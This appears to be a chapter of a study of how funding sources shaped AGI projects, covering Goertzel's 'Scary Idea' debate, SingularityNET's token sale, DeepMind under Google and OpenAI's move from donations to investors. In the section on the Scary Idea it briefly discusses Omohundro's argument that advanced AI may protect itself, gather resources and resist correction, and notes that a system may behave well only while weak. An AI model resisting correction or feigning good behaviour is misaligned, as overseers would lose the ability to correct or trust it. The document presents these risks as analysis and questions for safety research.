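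### The dispute over the "Scary Idea"

In 2010, readers influenced by the Singularity Institute told Goertzel that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it wouldn't kill everyone. He replied in a blog post, which IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, republished. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had found no clear written argument for it, so he put one together himself:

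- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
- At some level of intelligence, an AGI is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people cannot stop it. This is a "hard takeoff".
- Unless the AGI started from a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff would very probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

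Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible but was unconvinced by the rest. He argued that human values are fairly robust because they have changed over time and take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, because nobody knows how to turn "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. He preferred to build "artificial toddlers" and other early systems, study their ethics, and then decide whether to continue or pause.

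Much of the institute's case holds despite these objections. Yudkowsky's point about fragile values can be true even if human values change. If a very powerful system pursues a goal that leaves out something people care about, it has no reason to preserve that thing. The variety of human cultures is weak evidence against this, since people in all of them have similar brains. Goertzel and Pitt themselves cite Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals. A system with these tendencies might resist correction.

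This also weakens the plan to learn from artificial toddlers, because a system may behave well only while it is weak. Goertzel and Pitt similarly think that the behaviour of AGIs with human-like motives is hard to predict as their intelligence increases. Goertzel has a stronger argument when he says that showing a disaster is possible doesn't show it is likely. That counts against the claim that disaster is "highly likely", but even a 10% chance of extinction would be a good reason to put safety research first.

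The institute also had no safe design to offer, and its own restraint did nothing to stop other developers. Goertzel thought that delay would mean the deaths of people advanced AI could have saved, and that people misusing early AGI were a more definite danger than a hard takeoff. According to him, the institute's researchers did no practical AGI work because of the Scary Idea. A donor who believed it had little reason to fund OpenCog, so the project lost the backer most concerned about its risks.

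The two sides kept talking. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser (2012), then the institute's director, began with points of agreement, including that humanity was on a risky course. In 2010, Goertzel had named the philosopher Nick Bostrom as someone who didn't accept the Scary Idea. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) reviewed a book in which Bostrom called advanced AI a potentially major existential risk. In the debate with Shapira, Goertzel said he had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would probably become compassionate even from a bad start, but hadn't "quite managed to yet". He still argued for going faster.

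### $36 million in about a minute

SingularityNET is a marketplace where developers sell AI services and customers pay in digital tokens. Its founders hoped these services would eventually combine into a coordinated AGI. They called the token AGI and had the robot Sophia announce its sale at a technology conference in Lisbon, as Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017) reported.

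The public sale in December 2017 reached its $36 million limit in under 60 seconds, according to the press release printed by FinSMEs (2017), or 66 seconds, according to finews.asia. More than 20,000 people had registered, with total demand of $361 million. Identity and money-laundering checks cut them to 5,000, which makes the average purchase about $7,200. Simone Giacomelli, a co-founder, said it was responsible not to raise too much. In *SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, a short note on his website, Goertzel credits the result to new collaborators and six months of work on publicity, fundraising, token design and legal matters.

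The founders promised token holders a form of democratic governance as well as use of the tokens on the marketplace. SingularityNET introduced votes on proposed changes in October 2020, according to CoinMarketCap. But holders had none of a venture investor's formal rights, and with thousands of small buyers and no lead investor, nobody was well placed to bargain over research plans or safety rules.

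The token's price can still put pressure on the project. Suppose a project keeps 200 million tokens in reserve and spends $10 million a year. At 10 cents a token, the reserve will last two years. If the price falls to 5 cents, it will last one year, and selling many tokens to pay salaries may push the price down further. An announcement that raises the price to 15 cents extends the reserve to three years. Venture investors usually judge a company when it needs another round of funding, but token buyers can do so at any time. The project therefore benefits from frequent good news, which may or may not come from faster research, while a few months of safety testing without announcements give buyers little reason to pay more.

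Some of SingularityNET's plans were much closer to products than to AGI. In its revised white paper, SingularityNET (2019) listed services for social robots then in development, including a dialogue engine built on OpenCog and face-recognition software. It also promised to make the technology benevolent by human standards and to reward beneficial participants. Such rewards may encourage useful services, but they don't give anyone the authority to stop a dangerous one.

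### From the AGI token to FET

In March 2024, SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with two other token projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. They agreed to merge their tokens into Fetch.ai's token, FET. The Weal's *FET and AI Tokens Finalize Merger Into Super-Token Ecosystem* (2026) gives the conversion rate for SingularityNET's token, by then called AGIX, as 0.433350 of the merged token. The merged token's price also depended on what the other members did.

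Ocean Protocol left the alliance in October 2025, saying it needed independent control of its token's economics, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Ocean also said that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert tokens from a separate community treasury into FET. Forkast quotes Ocean's complaint that the alliance was slow and "prioritizing show over practical product development". One would expect this behaviour from projects that depend on a token price, but the complaint comes from one side of a bitter dispute, and Fetch.ai and SingularityNET reject it.

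By September 2026, the active members were Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS, a computing network that had joined in 2024. A New York lawsuit between parties linked to Fetch.ai and Ocean was still pending, according to Blockworks' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Token Transparency Filing*. FET pays for transactions and AI services on Fetch.ai's network. Any holder can propose a change by paying a deposit, and holders who have locked up their tokens vote on it over five days. Fetch.ai allocates $10 million a year to projects that build AI agents with its tools. People who bought AGI tokens in 2017 and kept them through the merger ended up with a stake in a broader business, and AGI research is only one part of it.

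### Grants and investments from Sentient

In June 2026, the nonprofit Sentient Foundation announced a $42 million programme for open-source AGI. The Next Web's *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* (2026) reports that the programme will combine grants with investments in start-ups. An advisory council from the open-source community will help set its priorities. Supporters include Alibaba Cloud, the asset manager Franklin Templeton and Princeton University.

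The grants could pay for the unglamorous maintenance that OpenCog struggled to get done. The investments bring back an investor who may want growth and an exit, though the foundation calls its terms founder-friendly. Recipients only have to keep one critical element open and show that it contributes to adoption, innovation or the growth of the wider ecosystem. A start-up could meet this requirement by publishing a useful tool while keeping its main model private, so outsiders couldn't check the part most likely to be dangerous.

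The programme is also small by 2026 standards. OpenAI alone raised about 2,900 times as much in the first quarter. Sentient's money could fund many small teams for years, but it couldn't pay for training a frontier model.

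## DeepMind: venture capital, then sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Venture investors funded its first three years, and Google has owned it since January 2014. Because the founders kept the same aim after the sale, the case shows fairly directly what changes when a parent company replaces a project's investors. It also shows what happened when a strong competitor appeared while Google still owned DeepMind.

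### Finding investors in 2010

In August 2010, Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The investor Peter Thiel funded the conference, which drew people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson that relies heavily on anonymous sources, describes the talk as a pretext for getting a minute with Thiel. Yudkowsky, whose institute had sponsored OpenCog, introduced the two men, according to *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*. The introduction helped DeepMind find its first big backer, although Yudkowsky is one of the best-known critics of rushing towards AGI.

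Hassabis talked to Thiel about chess at a party at Thiel's house, explaining that the bishop and the knight have different strengths but the same value. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) takes this story from The New York Times. Thiel needed little persuading about AGI itself. At the previous year's summit, he had said his biggest fear for the future was that the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive.

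By Hodson's figures, DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders when the AI* reports that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis persuaded him to leave it in London. Luke Nosek represented Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, on the board, where a DeepMind spokesperson said the founders always held a majority. None of these known demands concerned safety or a product.

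LittleSis lists four other early owners: Horizons Ventures (the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing's investment firm), Elon Musk, the technology entrepreneur Scott Banister, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also funds research on AI risk. In an online discussion, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn wrote that his fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%, so he was not one of DeepMind's first backers, as people sometimes describe him. His stake was too small to change the outcome of a vote, though it might have led the company to listen to his concerns.

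According to a public filing cited by Pulse, Founders Fund held 27.4% of DeepMind's shares at the time of the sale, Hassabis 20.9%, Suleyman 5.3%, Legg 4.5% and Musk 3.1%. On these figures, the three founders together held 30.7%, although Pulse claims that the fund owned more than they did.

### Why the founders sold

*Book review*, a LessWrong post summarising Mallaby's book, reports that Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and, oddly for the time, too mainstream. His decision is a real example of the control through staged funding that Weiss describes. Technology companies were also starting to compete for the few people who could train neural networks, which pushed up salaries. Hassabis was spending half his time raising money in California and hated it.

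Hodson says that DeepMind didn't need to sell, since it had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games. Both accounts could be true, because a company can have enough cash for the next year and still be unable to pay for the computing power it expects to need in five years. Hassabis has since said that he knew he was underselling in some ways, and that he teamed up with Google mostly for its computing power.

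Musk and Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind. Musk's boasting about his stake had helped bring the company to the attention of Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google confirmed the purchase but not the price, and press estimates ranged from $400 million to $650 million.

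At a sale price of $600 million, the figure most often given, Founders Fund's shares were worth about $164 million. Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000%. They got it a little over three years after DeepMind's founding, sooner than startups are typically sold. DeepMind had no significant product, so the investors were relying on a buyer that wanted its staff and research. The sale therefore does not show whether venture investors would have waited ten years for results.

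### What Google's money paid for

DeepMind filed accounts in Britain as a separate company, so outsiders can see roughly what Google's support was worth.

| Year | Result | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Loss of £54.3 million | £44.3 million went on staff and related costs |
| 2017 | Loss of £282 million | £200 million went on staff; DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million |
| 2019 | Loss of £477 million | The parent group wrote off £1.1 billion of debt |
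| 2020 | Profit of £44 million | Revenue of £826 million came from other Alphabet companies |

In 2017, DeepMind lost as much as its first £2 million about every two and a half days. Its 2020 profit is less informative than it seems, because Alphabet (Google's parent company since 2015) was both its owner and its customer. Outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in revenue came from DeepMind doing more useful work and how much came from other parts of Alphabet paying more for the same work.

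The money gave DeepMind time for research that had no obvious customers. In 2016, its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, about ten years earlier than experts had expected. Its AlphaFold system, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did better than its competitors in a 2018 test, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of a Nobel prize for it in 2024. A venture fund that invested in 2010 would have been near the end of its life before AlphaFold was good enough for most biologists to use.

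Even so, DeepMind's position wasn't entirely secure. Alphabet's other loss-making projects had drawn the attention of its chief financial officer, Ruth Porat. Alphabet had put one of them, Google Fiber, on hold, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated". Hodson describes DeepMind's steady publicity as partly a way to show Alphabet's leaders that the company was worth keeping. Some researchers also complained about the layers of approval they needed before publishing. DeepMind wanted to avoid alarming the public about AGI, but the policy also suited Alphabet, which had a reputation to protect.

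### The ethics board

The founders also tried to limit what Google could do with their work. The deal included an AI ethics board, according to *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, a Christian Science Monitor report from the week of the sale. The founders have said that Google also promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Neither company has published the terms.

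Hodson's account is the most detailed, but its central claim comes from one anonymous person who knew about the deal. This person said that in the year before the sale, the companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior London barristers. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. A second source said that all three founders were on the panel. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

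If this is accurate, the founders got more than most investors' contracts would have given them. But the right applied only to AGI, and Hodson doesn't report who would decide whether DeepMind had built it. The agreement might not have covered earlier systems, even dangerous ones.

The Guardian repeatedly asked who was on the board and whether it had met, and got one answer on the record. In January 2016, Hassabis said that the board had convened and was going well, and that its discussions were confidential because the board was internal. His answer is good evidence that the board existed, but not that it could overrule anyone.

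Mallaby describes a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, which was founded in 2015 partly in response to Google's lead. Hassabis felt double-crossed. An oversight board needs members who understand AI and are somewhat independent of the company, but in 2015 such people were also well placed to start or fund a rival.

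DeepMind's health division shows how a parent company could take over work that its subsidiary had made promises about. Suleyman built an app that warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse, and he set up an Independent Review Panel because the work used sensitive records. In 2016, he wrote that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018, Google took over the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that patient data couldn't be used for other Google products.

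One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already left in December 2017. According to people familiar with the matter, he thought the panel was mostly window-dressing, and Suleyman scoffed when he asked for powers like those of a company director. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it, saying members could speak publicly about what they found. That is a real power, but members could use it only after the fact, and it didn't stop Google from taking over the division.

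### The failed bid for independence

Hassabis and Suleyman then tried to get the whole company out of Google's control. They got Hoffman to pledge $1 billion for a spin-out, and lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book. The founders also considered a legal structure used by nonprofits, since they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. The Wall Street Journal revealed this, citing people familiar with the plans, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes its report.

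DeepMind's accounts help explain why the bid failed. The company lost about $660 million in 2019, so Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted roughly eighteen months, and an independent DeepMind would also have had to find its own computing power. The founders' main leverage was that their loyal researchers might have followed them to a competitor. That probably helped DeepMind keep its freedom to choose research topics for years, but it wasn't enough to make Google give up an asset it had spent so much on.

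Hassabis told staff on the same call that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The reviewers would therefore answer to the company that profited from the work. The promise about military use became much weaker in February 2025, when Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together.

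### After ChatGPT

Until late 2022, Google was slower to release chatbots than it needed to be. DeepMind described one called Sparrow in a September 2022 paper but didn't release it. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a small startup because it had more reputation to lose, CNBC reported. The models would predict this behavior from a backer with other businesses at risk.

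Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day after a promotional demonstration contained a factual error. Google still opened Bard to the public the next month. Hassabis told Mallaby that spring, "This is wartime". An owner with a lot to lose from an accident may also have a lot to lose from releasing a product late, and a rival's threat to Google's search business made delay look like the greater danger.

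In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, under Hassabis. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that the purpose was to "significantly accelerate" progress. While the two groups competed for computing power, neither could easily get enough to train a frontier model. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that the merged group was like a nuclear power plant plugged into the rest of the company, since its models now run inside products such as Search and YouTube. In The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026), he also described a return to a "startup or entrepreneurial" way of working.

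Google owned and funded DeepMind both before and after ChatGPT's release, so neither ownership nor funding can explain the change of pace by itself. The timing fits the race model's prediction that a project speeds up when it has a close competitor, whoever pays for it. But ownership made the response easier, because Google could merge two labs and redirect their computing power, which an independent DeepMind could have refused.

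### Safety rules and the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google DeepMind published its first frontier safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. It sets "critical capability levels", points at which, without extra safeguards, a model could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. The company tests its models for early signs that they are approaching these levels. Under the February 2025 version, a model that has reached a critical level can go on general release only after a governance body inside Google accepts the case that it is safe.

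Gemini 2.5 Pro soon led to a dispute over how open Google was about its safety testing. Google released an experimental version on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, without a safety report. On 16 April it published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Critics complained that the card left out the results they most wanted, from tests under the Framework. Google added more information in the following weeks and published a full technical report in June. In it, Google said that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but hadn't reached the critical level.

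In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking promises it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Companies there had agreed to be open about their risk assessments and to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. It had earlier said that experimental releases were for gathering feedback and that it would publish full documentation when a model became generally available.

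The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing test results, so it is hard to show that Google broke them. Late documents also don't prove that the tests were late. But for three weeks, outsiders had to rely on the company's assurance that the model was safe. Calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse when anyone can use it for free, because any dangerous ability is available from the first day.

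### A rich parent in a race

In early 2026, having a rich parent company still looked like a big advantage. Hassabis told Axios that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money, for example through advertising, while OpenAI was testing ads and projecting a $14 billion loss for the year. By July, Alphabet's spending on data centres and other equipment had pushed its free cash flow (the cash left after such investment) below zero for the first time since its 2004 stock market listing. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports that Google's models were about six months behind the frontier in coding. Alphabet wasn't short of money, since its quarterly revenue was $120 billion and growing by 24%, but it had more reason to ask how much DeepMind was earning.

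Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He kept his job at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Albergotti's sources say that nobody forced him out and that he had lost interest in being a technology executive. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission of building AI responsibly hadn't changed and that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). One Google executive expected the change to speed up AI development.

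Dean left the same day to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, with three senior colleagues. He said that outside a listed company he could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply it with cloud computing, so Dean will still depend partly on his old employer.

A parent company's money didn't guarantee speed either. By August, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. There had been a wave of staff protests and departures, and some Google employees blamed the delay partly on low morale. Google later shelved the model, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026). On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and initially limited access to it.

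## OpenAI: from donations to investors

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab. Its founders included Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

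OpenAI relied on donations for just over three years, then created a company that investors could put money into. In October 2025, that company became a public benefit corporation with no cap on its investors' profits. A lawsuit has made many of the founders' emails public, so there is better evidence of why donations weren't enough and what the new backers wanted than there is for most AGI projects.

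### How much of the $1 billion arrived

Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. At its launch, OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments from donors including Musk, Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and the Indian technology company Infosys. It expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

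The nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), a reply to his lawsuit. The total, roughly $135 million, is about 13.5% of the $1 billion headline figure. Most donors didn't necessarily break a promise, since OpenAI had never planned to spend $1 billion quickly. That reasoning doesn't apply to Musk's offer to fill any gap, because he stopped paying during a dispute over who would control the lab.

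In November 2015, Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would also mention this rule.

### Why the founders gave up on donations

In June 2017, Sutskever explained to Musk why OpenAI needed far more computing power. Large clusters had once let a lab run more experiments at a time, but not much bigger experiments, so a university group could still compete with Google. Newer methods let hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train neural networks) work on a single experiment. Sutskever thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI (2024) published these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, as part of its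 public defence against Musk.

A month later, Sutskever asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He believed AGI might ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware, with spending rising exponentially each year.

Donors could have paid for a first year of spending at $18 million. If spending had then tripled every year, it would have reached $54 million in the second year and $162 million in the third. The three-year total of $234 million is well above what OpenAI's donors gave in its whole history.

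In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the people he and Sutskever had been talking to had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. The founders also considered a token sale, weeks after SingularityNET held one. Musk refused to support the idea because he expected OpenAI to lose its credibility, and Brockman replied that the others had been moving towards the same view.

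OpenAI chose which emails to publish, so they may make its change of course look more unavoidable than it was. Even so, they show that it wasn't about to run out of money. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. It could have gone on as a smaller lab, but it wanted to keep up with Google. Nine days later, Musk wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He thought that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough to keep up.

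### What Musk wanted for his money

According to OpenAI, the founders and Musk had agreed by the summer of 2017 that the next step was to create a for-profit company. Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. On 20 September, they wrote to him that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that part of OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AGI dictatorship.

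They also admitted that they hadn't pressed him about control because the idea of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. OpenAI had no investors yet, but the prospect of owning shares had already made two of its founders careless about control, a question they considered vital to the world.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018. He had given up to a third of the nonprofit's donations, so OpenAI already depended on a single backer before it took any investment. It could refuse his terms because Hoffman, another rich donor, was willing to step in.

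### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company called OpenAI LP, which took over most of its staff and research. OpenAI (2019) described the arrangement in a post named after the company:

1. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees with a stake were limited partners, who shared in the profits without running the business.
2. They all signed agreements that OpenAI's charter, its statement of purpose, came before their financial interests, even if that cost them their whole stake.
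3. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake. Those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's purpose, including on payouts.
4. Each investor agreed a cap on profits in advance. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.
5. Any returns above the caps went to the nonprofit.

Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If that person's share of the profits would otherwise have been $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit. Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture firm Khosla Ventures were among the first investors.

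A 100-fold cap is very generous. By Hodson's figures, DeepMind's early investors made roughly 50 times their money, so this cap wouldn't have reduced their returns. As the theory of capped returns suggests, such a high limit gives investors little reason to be more patient, at least until the company becomes extremely valuable. The cap mainly determined who would benefit if OpenAI succeeded on a scale with few precedents. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also changed its rules to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would exceed 200-fold after four years and 600-fold after ten.

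The board's powers were a more direct safeguard. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. OpenAI had also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise. The race model supports this idea, since a merger removes a competitor. But a promise to merge has little effect if no rival seems trustworthy or if none wants to merge.

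OpenAI said in 2019 that its daily work wouldn't change, and that for the time being it could do the most good by developing technology instead of commercial products. In June 2020, it began selling access to its language model GPT-3.

### Microsoft's money and machines

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's main supplier of computing power. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors were to have different caps. Microsoft also became the preferred partner for selling any OpenAI technology short of AGI. Brockman said that OpenAI could license a technology but did not have to, and would refuse if doing so went against its mission.

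TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes Microsoft's stake as a minority economic interest and notes that OpenAI's board could decide when the company had built AGI, which would end Microsoft's licences. According to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, later terms gave Microsoft 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and 49% after that.

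Microsoft formally had a large claim on OpenAI's profits and no vote on its board, but it also owned the data centres where OpenAI trained its models and ran them for customers. OpenAI depended on Microsoft every day, so refusing to license a technology to it would have been a serious step.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had full legal power to dismiss him, but four days later he was set to return. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes the reversal to a staff revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left.

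The revolt worked because the employees were OpenAI's most valuable asset and could leave. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to quit, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many held shares in OpenAI and were about to sell some in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. That deal was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. Some probably signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at a board that explained so little, and nobody can say how much the money mattered.

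The case closely fits Weiss's argument about dependence. If the board had held firm, it would have kept a company with few researchers, while Microsoft would have had the researchers, a licence to OpenAI's existing technology and the machines to run it on. The board also couldn't count on slowing the work down, since much of it might have continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

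An independent review by the law firm WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so it would be wrong to describe his reinstatement as investors overruling a decision about safety. The review also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. OpenAI's new board oversaw the review and published only a summary.

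Trust and safety are also hard to separate when a board relies on the chief executive for information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, a board trying to stop a dangerous release would have faced the same staff, investors and supplier.

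### Conditions in the investors' contracts

By 2024, new investors wanted to change OpenAI's structure. In October, the company raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if it didn't complete a conversion within two years. In March 2025, it announced a round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

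According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in the two rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if the nonprofit kept control. That is nearly 200 times as much as OpenAI ever received in donations. The reported conditions didn't cover release dates or safety tests, but they gave OpenAI a strong reason to drop rules it had adopted partly to protect safety from investors.

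According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, news broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control and take billions of dollars in equity. Weiss describes *Not for Private Gain*, an April 2025 open letter in which AI researchers, legal scholars and at least three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, either of whom could have blocked the restructuring, to stop it.

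After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control. The for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder (OpenAI, 2025, *Evolving OpenAI's structure*). Investors kept putting money in. They may have cared more about holding ordinary shares, with no cap on returns, than about who appointed the directors. They may also have concluded from Sam Altman's firing and reinstatement in 2023 that a nonprofit board would find it hard to act against them.

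### What happened to safety work

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released smaller versions first and the full one that November. The delay was a sacrifice for a lab trying to attract attention and money, though outside researchers disagreed about whether the danger justified it. OpenAI created its capped-profit company during the delay, so the arrival of investors didn't immediately end this kind of caution.

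In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, the team would be entitled to only 2% of the new total.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote on X that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that its research had become harder and harder to do. The same month, Fortune cited several people familiar with the team who said that it never received even the share of computing power it had been promised and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI closed the team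 and moved its remaining members to other groups.

Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He and Brockman pointed to the company's record of raising awareness of AGI's risks and developing ways to release systems safely. They did not publish figures for the team's computing power, which would have been the simplest way to answer the complaint. Leike ran the team, so he was in a good position to know what it had, but any research leader may feel short of computing power in a company where everyone wants more. The other accounts, although anonymous, make it less likely that he was simply disappointed.

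OpenAI also reportedly shortened its safety testing. It had spent about six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers now got only days to examine new models. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests, and still tested models thoroughly where they might pose catastrophic risks.

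Automation can shorten some tests without making them worse, but it can't fully replace outside experts who look for unexpected dangers. Setting a launch date before the tests are finished puts pressure on the people running them.

OpenAI had the same capped-profit structure and the same main backer in 2023 and 2024, so the structure alone can't explain why testing got shorter. Competition had increased, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Its April 2025 safety policy also allowed it to relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This fits the race model, but competition and funding were connected. OpenAI needed successful products to justify its rising valuation, and it had taken investors' money because it wanted to compete.

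### The October 2025 settlement

When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the new corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's page about its structure. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares after 15 years if the share price has risen above a set level.

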